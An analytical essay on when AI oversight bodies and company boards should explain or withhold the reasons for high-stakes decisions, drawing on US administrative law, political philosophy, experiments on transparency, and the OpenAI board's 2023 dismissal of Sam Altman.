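# Reason-Giving and Confidentiality in High-Stakes AI Safety Decisions

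## What it means to give reasons, and why they are withheld

Reason-giving means stating the grounds for a decision to the people it affects, to someone who reviews it, or to the public. In AI safety it matters most when an oversight body (a board, committee, regulator or ministry with power to stop an AI deployment or remove a company's leader) uses that power. Such a decision can cost a company much of its revenue or end a career, and those affected usually want to know why. But the grounds may include details that would help someone make a weapon, classified material, or something a witness said in confidence. A duty to give reasons requires the body to state its grounds even then, at least to somebody. Some oversight bodies have this duty, and others may lawfully say nothing.

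### Five levels of disclosure

Suppose an AI company plans to release a new model in March, and an independent safety committee can block its releases. The committee recruits twenty volunteers with no laboratory training and sets them a harmless task that stands in for one difficult step in making a dangerous pathogen. Ten of them work with the model and ten with a search engine. Seven of the volunteers using the model succeed, compared with one of those using the search engine. The committee blocks the release and now has roughly five choices about what to write.

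| Level | What the committee writes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | "The committee has not approved the release." |
| Category of concern | "The committee has not approved the release, because of a risk of biological misuse." |
| Gist | "In a controlled test, untrained people completed a laboratory step that normally takes expert skill, far more often with the model than with a search engine. The model's safeguards did not stop them." |
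| Full reasons with redactions | The whole written decision, including the test design, the numbers, the threshold for blocking a release and any dissent. Black bars cover the name of the step and the model's answers. |
| Everything | The same decision without the bars, plus the transcripts, the laboratory protocol and the names of the testers. |

The company most needs a gist, meaning a summary of the secret grounds detailed enough for it to answer them. If it has read only the words "biological misuse", it can protest, but it has no specific claim to answer. With the gist, its engineers can object that the committee tested an early version without the final filters, or that the stand-in task is easier than the real one. The redacted decision allows more detailed objections, such as that ten people per group is a small sample.

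The levels are only a rough scale, because redaction, the removal of passages from a document before someone shares or publishes it, can be light or heavy. If the redactions cover the test result itself, the company learns no more than the category, even from a forty-page document.

### Reasons, evidence and audiences

In a comparison of administrative law in the United States, England and Australia, the legal scholar Cane (2015) distinguishes records, which document what officials did, from reasons, which are the explanations or justifications officials offer. The committee's reason is that the model gives untrained people substantial help with a dangerous step. Its evidence is the transcripts, the protocol and the scores. The committee can disclose the reason and withhold nearly all of the evidence, but readers must then trust that the tests support the reason.

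In *The Declaration of Independence as Kindling the American Culture of Reason-Giving*, the law professor Kochan (2026) finds two kinds of reasons in the Declaration: the general conditions under which a people may break with its government, and a list of facts meant to show that the king's conduct met them. The committee's reasons also divide into a standard (it blocks models that give substantial help with such steps) and a finding (this model does). The standard is usually harmless to publish, and the committee can publish it before testing anything. Doing so leaves less to keep secret later and makes it harder for the committee to invent a standard to fit a decision it has already made.

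How much to disclose also depends on who receives it. The affected party, here the company, needs enough to correct a mistake. A reviewer, such as a court or an outside evaluator with access, needs the evidence to check whether it supports the reason. Staff deciding whether to stay and investors deciding whether to keep their money in mostly want to know how serious the problem is and how long it will last. In many cases the public has the weakest claim to detail, and disclosure to the public is the hardest to reverse. A committee can choose a different level for each audience: everything for a judge, redacted reasons for the company, a gist for the staff, and only the category of reason for newspapers. But information given to one group can leak to another, and a gist sent to several thousand employees will probably reach a journalist within the day.

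Kochan collects the benefits that lawyers and philosophers have claimed for giving reasons. It shows respect to the people who must live with a decision, builds trust and a willingness to comply, and commits the decision-maker to a position that others can later hold against it. Officials who expect their reasons to be scrutinized also tend to deliberate more carefully. Some of these benefits do not require publicity. A committee that must defend its decision to one well-informed reviewer in private has a motive to think harder, but it is difficult to earn public trust with a document the public never sees.

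Some of these benefits concern normative legitimacy, which is a body's right to decide, and others concern perceived legitimacy, which is the acceptance of that right by the people affected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2010) describes authority, a closely related idea, as a right to rule. Song, in *Legitimacy as Affirmation*, treats perceived legitimacy as a largely empirical matter of citizens' attitudes toward their state. A body can have either kind of legitimacy without the other. A committee with a proper mandate and sound tests may face a staff revolt because it gave no reasons, and one that exceeded its powers may win acceptance with a fluent but false explanation. Theorists disagree about whether normative legitimacy requires an explanation at all, and experimenters have measured how far explanations produce perceived legitimacy.

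Philosophers developed these ideas mainly for states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*, recent writers tend to find that scope too narrow, though they have international institutions in mind. Applying the ideas to a company's board goes a step further. That seems reasonable when the board's decision affects millions of people who never agreed to its authority, but a board also has a simpler claim to decide, since the owners or the founding documents gave it the job.

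### Five grounds for silence

An oversight body may have five grounds for withholding its reasons: hazardous information, state secrets, trade secrets, the protection of a person (a source, or someone whose privacy is at stake) and legal privilege. Hazardous information is true information whose release would help someone cause serious harm. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) named the wider category, and *Types of information hazards*, a summary of Bostrom's categories on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists several that bear on how much the body can say. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, so the body can withhold the evidence and still safely give the gist of its reason. An idea hazard lies in the general idea, which is dangerous even without the details, so even the gist would be hazardous. An attention hazard arises when drawing attention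 to something already known raises the risk, which can prevent the body from naming even the category of its concern. For example, announcing that a certain model is unusually good at biology would show a would-be attacker which model to steal.

State secrets more often cover the evidence for a decision than the reason for it, because governments often want to hide how they learned something. Suppose a ministry halts a model after intercepting a message showing that a foreign intelligence service has copied the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. The ministry may be able to disclose the theft while keeping the message secret. But if only a handful of people knew of the theft, any mention of it would expose the interception, so the reason would have to be kept secret too.

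Trade secrets, such as a training method or a customer list, are nearly always part of the evidence, and a committee can call a model dangerous without describing how the company built it. Trade secrets also justify withholding reasons only from people who do not already know them. A company knows its own methods, so a committee cannot sensibly cite trade secrecy as grounds for telling the company nothing unless the secret belongs to a competitor or to the firm that designed the test.

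Reasons may be withheld to protect a person, either by shielding a source or by keeping someone's private life private. Shielding a source means withholding the name and any details that would point to it. If four people attended a meeting, even a summary of what happened there may identify the one who reported it, and then the reason has to be withheld too. The clearest case involving private life is a board that removes an executive, perhaps because of an illness or a relationship. The executive already knows the reason, so privacy justifies silence toward staff, investors and the public, but hardly ever toward the executive.

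Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made for the purpose of legal advice. It does not protect the underlying facts, so the committee's test results do not become privileged because they were sent to a lawyer. The privilege covers the reason for a decision only when that reason is the legal advice itself, for instance that a release would break a particular statute. The client may waive the privilege, but in US courts disclosing part of the advice can forfeit protection for the rest, which gives lawyers a motive to recommend saying nothing.

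Outsiders cannot tell these five grounds apart, or distinguish them from a sixth possibility, that the body has no good reason. A committee withholding hazardous transcripts can publish the same sentence as a committee acting on a grudge. Naming the ground for silence usually has little downside, and it gives a reviewer something definite to check.

### What US law requires of federal agencies

Kochan points out that a legal duty to give reasons is the exception in American government. Congress, the courts, juries and, for the most part, the President have no general legal duty to explain their decisions, but administrative agencies do, and courts enforce that duty. Kochan cites a study in which inadequate reasoning accounted for 20.7% of the cases that courts sent back to agencies in 1985.

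The written source of the duty is a 1946 statute with modest requirements. Section 555(e) of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, in the National Archives' text, requires an agency that denies a written application, petition or other request to give prompt notice with a "brief statement of the grounds for denial". The agency may omit the statement if it is affirming an earlier denial or if the denial is self-explanatory. The U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* requires a concise statement of the basis and purpose of general rules, and an agency that skips public consultation for good cause must briefly say why. In formal hearings, the U.S. Code entitles parties to notice of the facts and law asserted against them, with an exception for military and foreign affairs functions.

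An agency that refuses a company a licence therefore owes it a brief statement of its grounds. The wording of section 555(e) does not cover an order to switch off a model if the company had requested nothing. Such an order would still count as agency action, which the Act defines broadly enough to include prohibitions. Courts reviewing agency action have developed a more demanding duty to give reasons than the one in the statute.

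The central rule is that a court judges an agency's decision by the reasons the agency relied on when it made the decision. It comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). While a utility holding company was reorganising under the Commission's supervision, its managers bought preferred shares that would have become more than a tenth of the new company's common stock. The Commission found no fraud, but it made the managers give up the shares at cost plus 4% interest because it held that judge-made principles of fairness forbade such purchases. The Supreme Court found no such prohibition in the cases the Commission cited. The Commission then defended the order on a different ground, its long experience of how much power managers hold during a reorganisation. The Court accepted that the Commission might have reached a valid decision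 on that basis. But the Court would judge "what the Commission did, not … what it might have done", and the Commission had not based its order on that experience.

The rule against after-the-fact reasons bars a body from defending a decision on grounds it first offered after making the decision or being challenged on it. The U.S. Supreme Court gave two arguments for the rule. Judges cannot review a decision without knowing the considerations behind it, and if they uphold it on a ground the agency never adopted, they are making a choice that Congress gave to the agency. The Court did not demand any particular form or "artistic refinement" in the reasons. Even so, Justice Black, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the Securities and Exchange Commission's grounds were already clear enough and warned that requiring detailed findings could slow agencies down. He also predicted that the Commission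 would simply rewrite its decision. The Commission did reach the same result with a recast rationale, and the Court upheld the order in 1947 in *SEC v. Chenery Corp*. The rule may therefore not change the outcome, but it does force an agency to commit itself to a reason. A regulator that blocked an AI model on a mistaken legal ground could not defend that order in court with alarming test results it had never relied on, and would have to decide again.

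In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how good an agency's reasons must be. In 1977 the government had ordered carmakers to phase in airbags or automatic seatbelts, but the road safety agency withdrew the order in 1981. It explained that manufacturers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, that drivers could easily detach most of them permanently, and that the safety gain no longer justified a cost of around $1 billion. The agency had not considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags, and the Court held its explanation inadequate.

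Under this test, an agency must show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". A court may set aside a decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not mean it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expertise. Short reasons can pass, because the Court tolerates some lack of clarity where it can tell how the agency reached its decision. A judge can often spot a neglected alternative from the explanation alone, but needs the administrative record (the documents the agency had before it when it decided) to see whether the explanation contradicts the evidence.

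Reasons can satisfy all of this and still be false. In March 2018 the Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship because the Justice Department wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, a law against racial discrimination in elections. Litigation brought more than 12,000 pages of internal papers into the record, and they contradicted his account. Ross had started work on the question about a week after taking office. The Commerce Department's policy director, who did not know why Ross wanted it, set out to "find the best rationale", and staff approached two other offices before Ross contacted the Attorney General directly. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the evidence could support the decision but sent it back because the only stated reason appeared to be contrived.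 The administration dropped the question within weeks, which probably made the pending challenges moot (Congressional Research Service, 2019).

For bodies that keep secrets, the most useful part of the ruling is the Supreme Court's distinction between withholding a reason and inventing one. A court may not reject a decision merely because the agency had other reasons it did not state, and the opinion lists national security and foreign relations among the considerations that routinely go unstated. An agency can therefore keep a classified reason to itself if the reason it publishes is genuine and sufficient, but it cannot publish a cover story. The challengers proved the pretext from internal papers, and a contrived reason would be much harder to expose if those papers were classified. Justice Thomas objected in dissent that the Court had never before struck down an agency's decision solely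 because it doubted the agency's sincerity, and he feared endless disputes over motive. Eidelson, in the *Yale Law Journal*, sees the case as part of a turn toward accountability, in which agencies owe reasons to the public as well as to judges.

The doctrine is less secure than its age suggests. Pierce (2026), in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, wants courts to keep it, because without it policy could swing from one extreme to the other with each new president. But Pierce concedes that its strong form has little basis in the statute's words. In 2008, for example, a federal appeals court ruled that the communications regulator could not redact parts of staff studies it had relied on to make a rule. Brett Kavanaugh, then on that court, followed precedent but wrote that nothing in the Act's text required such disclosure. Kavanaugh now sits on the Supreme Court,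 and Pierce notes that the same reasoning could lead it to undo *State Farm*. The Court has not done so yet, and in 2025 it unanimously applied the related duty to explain a change of position.

The larger gap is presidential action. The Court has held that the Act does not cover the President, who is not an agency, and by one count that Pierce cites, 137 statutes give the President power to act directly. A president who issues an order against an AI system might therefore have no duty under this doctrine to give reasons. Constitutional due process can still require some disclosure, as it did when a president ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind farms.

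None of this binds company boards. The U.S. Code's *Administrative Procedure* defines an agency as an authority of the United States government and a corporation as a "person" that agencies regulate. Neither *Chenery* nor *State Farm* prevents a board that dismisses its chief executive or shelves a model from withholding its reasons or offering new ones a week later. Any duty to explain its decisions must come from company and securities law, contracts, or promises in its own charter.

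## Arguments and experiments on whether legitimacy requires an explanation

No general law requires a company board to explain its decisions, so the case that it should rests on moral or political argument. Philosophers and legal scholars have made several such arguments, and they disagree as much about who should hear the reasons as about whether anyone should. These arguments concern normative legitimacy, which is the right to decide. Political scientists and psychologists have studied perceived legitimacy by testing whether people accept a decision more readily when it comes with an explanation.

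### A duty to the governed

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, makes the most demanding argument. Lazar wrote about companies and governments that use AI systems to govern people, for example by removing their posts or informing decisions about bail, but the argument applies to any high-stakes governing power. Governing here means settling, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution works. Good results do not make such power legitimate, according to Lazar. Those who hold it must also use it in the right way (procedural legitimacy) and have a right to use it (proper authority). The argument then runs as follows:

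1. Anyone who governs others in high-stakes matters needs procedural legitimacy and proper authority.
2. They have neither unless a reasonably competent member of the community can find out whether they have them.
3. Nobody can find this out unless those in power can explain how they decided and who authorised them.
4. Therefore those in power must be able to explain their decisions to the community.

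The second premise is the controversial one. Lazar supports it with an imaginary town that picks 100 litter constables by a secret computerised lottery and keeps no record. The next day a constable tells you to pick up some litter you did not drop. The constable cannot prove the appointment, and Lazar concludes that the town tried to grant authority and failed. Lazar also compares authorisation with consent. Consent counts for little when people do not know what they are consenting to, and they cannot withdraw it if they do not know they have given it.

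I don't think the case of the constables settles whether legitimacy requires an explanation. A badge would solve their problem without explaining why a constable fined one person and spared another.

Lazar relies on procedural legitimacy for that, arguing that nobody can check whether officials treat like cases alike, or hold them to account, without seeing something of how they decide. This half of the argument is stronger, but it shows only that somebody, not everybody, must be able to see how officials decide.

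Lazar's duty also requires only that those in power be able to explain their decisions if called on. An adequate explanation covers the rules they applied, the evidence they used and the authority they had, but it can leave out their private motives. An AI safety committee could publish most of that without describing any laboratory steps.

When secrecy is unavoidable, Lazar allows the political community's representatives to hear the explanation in a secure setting. They can stand in because the duty is owed mainly to that community and only secondarily to the person or company the decision affects. An army, for instance, doesn't owe its enemies an explanation of its AI-assisted decisions, but it owes one to the elected representatives of the people it protects. This makes the duty compatible with classified evidence but somewhat weakens the second premise, because citizens can no longer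 determine for themselves that the army is acting legitimately, only that their representatives have looked into it.

Representatives are also poorly placed to catch some mistakes. If a committee had tested a model without its final filters, the company's engineers would notice, but legislators probably would not. Lazar counts a chance to see the evidence and mount a defence among the requirements of procedural legitimacy, but adds that people often have no valid complaint if the decision against them was right on its merits. This qualification is little help when the company's defence is the best way to find out whether the decision was right.

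One objection to requiring explanations is that accuracy matters more. Most patients would choose a treatment that works for unknown reasons over a less effective one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that medicine has three advantages: trials can measure whether a treatment works, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. Oversight bodies usually lack at least the first advantage, because if a committee stops a release, nobody learns what the model would have done. Similarly, if a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have reoffended.

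It is less clear how far the argument applies to companies. Lazar holds that technology companies govern much of digital life, and that clicking "agree" does not authorise them to do so, because people have no reasonable alternative. On that view, a board that withdraws a model that hospitals and schools depend on probably owes the public an explanation. This duty seems weaker when a board dismisses its chief executive, which is mainly a staffing decision, unless the dismissal changes how the company will treat the people who rely on it.

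### Secrets defended in public

Kant proposed a less demanding test. An action that affects other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with being made public. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the test applies to the maxim and not to the action or the actual motive, so it may leave room for real secrets. A committee can hide a particular laboratory step while openly stating its principle of hiding such steps. Passing the test does not prove that the committee acted rightly, because Kant meant the test only to detect wrongs.

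Kant allows the publicity to be hypothetical, but the political theorist Dennis Thompson wanted an actual public argument. His article *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) became a standard defence of limited secrecy. Thompson argued that citizens of a democracy must be able to judge what officials do in their name, but that some policies they would endorse fail once the details are known. Citizens can still debate whether to permit a kind of secret without learning any particular secret of that kind. A secret can therefore be legitimate if officials publicly justify keeping it.

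An AI safety committee could meet this condition before it tests anything by publishing a policy that states which grounds it accepts for withholding an explanation, who reviews its use of them, and how long the secrecy lasts. Companies could then object to the policy before any of them knew whom it would hurt.

Thompson's condition works best for what legal scholars call shallow secrets, where outsiders know that officials are hiding something. Outsiders cannot debate a deep secret because they do not suspect it exists. The condition also does not specify who should apply the policy by comparing the public rule with the hidden facts.

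The essay *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* returns to Thompson's defence through the idea that political authority is content-independent. An order from a genuine authority gives people some reason to comply because of who issued it, whatever it requires. Even if people should comply with any order within the authority's mandate, they need to know the grounds for an order to tell whether the mandate covers it. A committee that may block models for biological danger, for example, has no authority to block one because a member owns shares in a rival, and outsiders who don't know the grounds cannot tell which has happened.

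### Reasons as commitments

Even a conscientious body may hesitate to explain itself, because giving a reason presumptively commits it to decide later cases the same way. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer described this commitment in a 1995 article, *Giving Reasons*, and again in the 2009 book *Thinking Like a Lawyer*. A reason is nearly always more general than the decision it supports. Someone who says they are carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that they will carry one whenever rain is forecast. Other people reasonably rely on such statements, so giving a reason resembles making a promise.

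Suppose a committee says it blocked a model because the model gave untrained people substantial help with a dangerous laboratory step. It must then block a rival's model that gives the same help, or say what is different. This protects the first company from being singled out, but it also constrains the committee in cases it did not foresee, such as a model available only to vetted vaccine laboratories.

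Schauer illustrates the commitment with two decisions of the US Supreme Court. In 1965 the Court struck down Connecticut's ban on contraceptives because it invaded privacy, and lawyers could then cite privacy in cases unrelated to contraception. In 1948 the Court had refused to let courts enforce racial restrictions on the sale of houses, reasoning that enforcement by a court turns private discrimination into action by the state. Applied consistently, that reasoning would have covered every will and every trespass claim with a racial motive, but the Court proved unwilling to extend it to them. A body can evidently abandon a reason it has given, though it then looks unprincipled.

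The same book contains good counterexamples to the claim that legitimacy always requires reasons. Juries give none for their verdicts. The Supreme Court does not explain why it declines to hear thousands of cases a year, and a trial judge can dispose of an objection with the word "overruled". Few people consider these decisions illegitimate. But a jury normally hears its evidence in open court, where both sides can contest it, and disbands after a single case, whereas an AI safety committee may hear its evidence in private and go on to make further decisions. The jury example shows that other safeguards can take the place of reasons, so it offers little support to a committee that lacks them.

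Schauer's concern that giving reasons constrains later decisions is a better argument for giving narrow reasons than for giving none. The committee can limit its statement to this model with these safeguards, as tested in March. That leaves it more freedom in later cases, although other companies learn less about what they may release.

### Reasons written for insiders

A commitment restrains a body only if somebody knows about it and can object when the body breaks it. In *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020), Deeks argues that a small audience inside government can partly fill this role. Deeks accepts that public reasons are almost always better, and so compares secret reasons with giving no reasons at all.

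According to this argument, officials who must write down their reasons for critical readers take longer, consult more widely and drop reasons they could not defend. Those readers can then object, or demand an explanation if an official later changes course. Neither effect requires publishing the reasons, so secret reasons should still improve decisions and constrain officials, though less than public reasons would.

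US law already requires some reasons of this kind. A judge on the secret court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance must write down each reason for refusing a warrant, so that a higher court can review the refusal. Under a defence statute for 2018, the executive must give Congress the legal, factual and policy grounds for any change in its framework for using military force. Classified briefings have a similar function, and Deeks urged Congress in a Lawfare piece to resist an administration's plan to cut back on in-person briefings. Officials also ask themselves how a decision would look in the *Washington Post*. The public sometimes gets to read the reasons. The Obama administration's targeted-killing policy was top secret, but because it was written down, people could request it under freedom of information law.

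Deeks acknowledges that reason-giving can fail. For several years officials relied on secret Justice Department memoranda that approved harsh interrogation methods. A British inquiry into the 2003 invasion of Iraq concluded that policymakers had not insisted on a very plausible legal justification. At the extreme, an official who classifies a document can satisfy the duty to give a reason by writing "section 1.4(b)". Deeks blames such failures partly on readers who share the writer's views or feel unable to object.

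Much of the evidence consists of examples like these, which support both sides, but Deeks also cites two experimental findings. In one, having to give reasons changed how people with a duty to others allocated goods. The other, from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, is more useful for designing an oversight body. People who expect to answer to an audience criticise their own reasoning in advance if they do not know the audience's views, but tend to shift their reasons toward those views if they do. A board that writes its reasons for its own chair may therefore gain little, and would do better with a reader whose verdict it cannot predict.

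Rahul Sagar is more pessimistic about such overseers in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013). They depend heavily on the executive for what they see, and they work out of public view. The public therefore cannot tell a diligent overseer from a compliant one, and has to trust the overseer instead of the official. Sagar concludes that unauthorised leaks, though dangerous, remain one of the few ways to expose serious abuse.

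Asking people to trust an overseer instead of the decision-maker can still be an improvement if the overseer has different interests and something to lose by being wrong. British courts use special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who argue against the secret evidence. *Secrecy Surrogates* (Deeks, 2020) identifies other outsiders who can challenge the US executive without revealing its secrets. They have this influence because the executive needs their cooperation, and they lose it when that need ends.

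### The case for silence

Someone could accept most of these arguments and still think that an oversight body should sometimes give no explanation. If a model is helping with an attack already under way, the body may have an hour to act, and drafting reasons takes time. Agreeing on them can take longer. US government lawyers have sometimes agreed that a national security programme was lawful but not on why, so requiring them to state one common reason could have blocked a decision they all supported. Reasons can also contain hazardous information, and even a careful summary gives a capable reader clues to it.

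Candour among the decision-makers also matters, and members who expect their discussion to be published may address the public instead of each other. *Open Procedures and public legitimacy* (de Fine Licht and Naurin, 2010) reports an argument by the economist Andrea Prat that people whose actions are observed may simply conform to what observers expect. A committee member with an unfashionable doubt about a popular model might keep it to herself.

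Each of these considerations, on its own, justifies less than complete silence. An emergency justifies acting first and explaining within days, but these emergencies are rarer than officials suggest. Deeks notes that even after the September 11, 2001 attacks, the US government took several weeks to begin operations against al-Qaeda and the Taliban. The hazard of disclosure usually justifies withholding only the details. The need for candour is a reason to keep the discussion private, but a body can still publish the grounds for its decision without saying who argued for what.

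A better argument for complete silence concerns patterns across many decisions. If a committee explains every decision except those involving biological hazards, a would-be attacker can infer from its silence that it has found such a hazard. To prevent this, the committee would have to say equally little when it has nothing dangerous to hide, which is unfair to the companies in the harmless cases. That unfairness may be justified if the hazardous cases are frequent or terrible enough. Even then, the committee can give full reasons to a cleared reviewer in every case, since outsiders would see no difference.

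### What a silent order tells an outsider

Silence is also evidence about the order itself, and a small calculation shows how much an independent reader can add. All the numbers are invented. Before hearing anything about an order, an outsider thinks it 70% likely to be sound, meaning that the evidence justifies it. Sound orders go unexplained 60% of the time, because some involve real secrets. Unsound orders go unexplained 90% of the time, because there is often nothing good to say for them. An independent reader with access to the secret grounds endorses 90% of sound orders and 20% of unsound ones. For 1,000 orders, this gives:

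| Orders | Sound | Unsound | Share that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Unexplained | 420 | 270 | about 61% |
| Unexplained, then endorsed by the reader | 378 | 54 | 87.5% |

Silence lowers the outsider's estimate that the order is sound from 70% to about 61%, and the independent reader's endorsement raises it to 87.5%. If the reader declines to endorse the order, the estimate falls to about 16%, because 216 of the 258 rejected orders are unsound. A body with a weak case therefore has a strong motive to avoid independent readers.

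The calculation assumes the outsider knows all these rates, but in practice they would be guesses. It assumes the reader sees every unexplained order and reports honestly. If the body chooses which orders to submit, an endorsement is weaker evidence about its work as a whole. The calculation also assumes the reader judges unexplained orders as accurately as any others, which is doubtful if the body controls the file and its worst mistakes are the best hidden.

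How much an endorsement raises the estimate depends heavily on the reader's standards. If the reader endorses 60% of unsound orders, an endorsement only brings the estimate back to 70%, where it stood before the silence. If the reader endorses 90% of them, an endorsement leaves the estimate unchanged. Silence itself would tell us nothing if sound and unsound orders went unexplained equally often, for instance because a statute forbade all explanation.

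On the same numbers, an order that comes with an explanation is about 90% likely to be sound, even before anyone reads the explanation. That advantage probably would not last once bodies noticed that explanations earned them trust, because those with unsound orders would start writing them too. Outsiders would then have to judge the content of each explanation.

### Experiments on acceptance

Experiments can show when people accept a decision, but not that the decision-maker had a right to make it.

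The most relevant experiments suggest that explaining a decision afterwards can win much of the acceptance that openness wins. *Does transparency generate legitimacy?* (De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues, 2011) used vignettes, short invented accounts of how representatives in a school had reached a decision. People were more willing to accept the procedure when the account gave them insight into the reasoning, even if they did not see the discussion itself. Decision-makers who met behind closed doors could significantly increase acceptance by carefully justifying the result afterwards. Full openness increased it further only when people saw that the discussion was respectful and rational.

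*When does transparency generate legitimacy?*, the version published in 2014, calls it naïve to assume a simple positive link between transparency and legitimacy. The result is mildly encouraging for an oversight body, because such a body can keep its deliberations private and still gain acceptance by publishing the reasons for its decisions. But school decisions are very different from decisions about pathogens, and the participants were judging a story. The study also did not test what happens when the decision-maker says that some of its reasons must stay secret.

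Higher stakes may weaken the effect of transparency. In an experiment with 1,032 participants, de Fine Licht (2014), *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects*, found transparency less effective in policy areas where decision-makers trade off human life and well-being. Many AI safety decisions involve such trade-offs. A committee that publishes how many deaths it would tolerate in exchange for a useful product is unlikely to win approval by disclosing this.

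In the two survey experiments in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, respondents found a decision much more acceptable when it went their way. A company that loses a year's revenue because of the committee's order will probably resent the order however good the explanation is, so its anger is weak evidence that the explanation was poor.

How information comes out may also matter. In a 2019 thesis, Mackeviciute compared information that a city council shared voluntarily with information that others disclosed. Knowing that the council had volunteered the information did not improve people's views, but a leak made them more likely to think the procedure unfair and the council untrustworthy, and made the decision seem less legitimate to them. If that result holds more widely, the main benefit of volunteering reasons may be that less information is left to be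 leaked. This was a single student experiment about local government, however, so it is weak evidence.

Older psychology research also suggests caution in interpreting acceptance. In a 1978 study by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, someone asked to go ahead of other people at a photocopier. An empty reason (that the person had to make copies) worked about as well as a real one when the request was small, but no longer worked better than giving none when the request was large. An order to stop using a model is closer to the large request, so "for safety reasons" alone may not satisfy a company for long, although it might satisfy people with nothing at stake.

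A 2003 meta-analysis by John Shaw, Eric Wild and Jason Colquitt found that explaining a decision generally made people feel more fairly treated. Excuses, in which decision-makers deny full responsibility, worked better than justifications, in which they accept responsibility and defend the choice. A regulator might therefore win more acceptance by saying that the law left it no option than by defending its own judgment, even when that judgment was the real reason.

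Mark Travers, Leaf Van Boven and Charles Judd reported in 2014 that people rated foreign policy information as higher in quality when they believed it had been secret. An official who hints at classified evidence may therefore gain some of the trust that a good explanation would earn, even if the evidence is weak.

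## OpenAI's board and the removal of Sam Altman, 2023

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, with a brief and unspecific explanation. Four days later it decided to rehire him. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary, and its directors had a duty to its mission of ensuring that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity, rather than to shareholders. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no seat on the board. OpenAI was not publicly traded, so the disclosure rules for listed companies did not apply.

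### Five days in November

The board had six members. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were co-founders who worked at the company; Brockman chaired the board and Sutskever was chief scientist. Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner were independent directors. Hayden Field reports in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* that on Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the independent directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They told neither Brockman nor Microsoft beforehand.

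The directors dismissed Altman on a video call on Friday, and OpenAI (2023) posted their announcement. They wrote that after a deliberative review they had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the board to do its job. They gave no example and did not say what subjects were involved. According to Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking*, many observers assumed there had to be a bigger reason, and some speculated about a clash over the pace of AI development or a technical breakthrough.

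In a memo to employees that leaked on Saturday, the company ruled out "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices" and blamed a breakdown in communications between Altman and the board. This left employees with less of an explanation than they had on Friday, because the company had excluded most of the usual grounds for dismissing a chief executive and had softened an accusation of dishonesty into a communication problem.

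Murati later testified that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification for removing Altman, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Toner said Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also asked why the board had dismissed Altman, but he told the court that the directors "never gave me a specific answer", according to Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI*.

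The directors wrote to staff on Sunday night, calling the dismissal "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". They repeated Friday's explanation in stronger words, saying Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. They also replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. While they were arranging this, Murati texted Altman that they had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. Just before midnight, Nadella announced Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new research team, as VentureBeat reported.

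Shear had asked for the reasons before accepting the job. Early on Monday he wrote on X that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning was completely different. He did not reveal that reasoning, according to AIPressRoom's *The Mystery at the Heart of the OpenAI Chaos*, a copy of a Wired article. Nearly 500 employees signed a letter that day threatening to quit, and the total soon passed 750. They objected to the board's process and complained that the board had never provided written evidence despite many requests for specific facts. Murati was the first to sign, and Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed.

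On Tuesday 21 November the board decided to rehire Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, and D'Angelo kept his. The directors had by then explained themselves in private to at least two people, Murati and Shear, but neither passed the reasons on to employees.

### The reasons that came out later

Toner first spoke publicly at length six months later, in an interview where she accused Altman of repeated dishonesty (Fortune, 2024). Sworn accounts followed in May 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, another co-founder, who accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission.

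Toner testified that no single event had caused the dismissal. She described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). One example was that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, 2026, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*). McCauley listed similar concerns and added that senior managers had complained about Altman. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she testified (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

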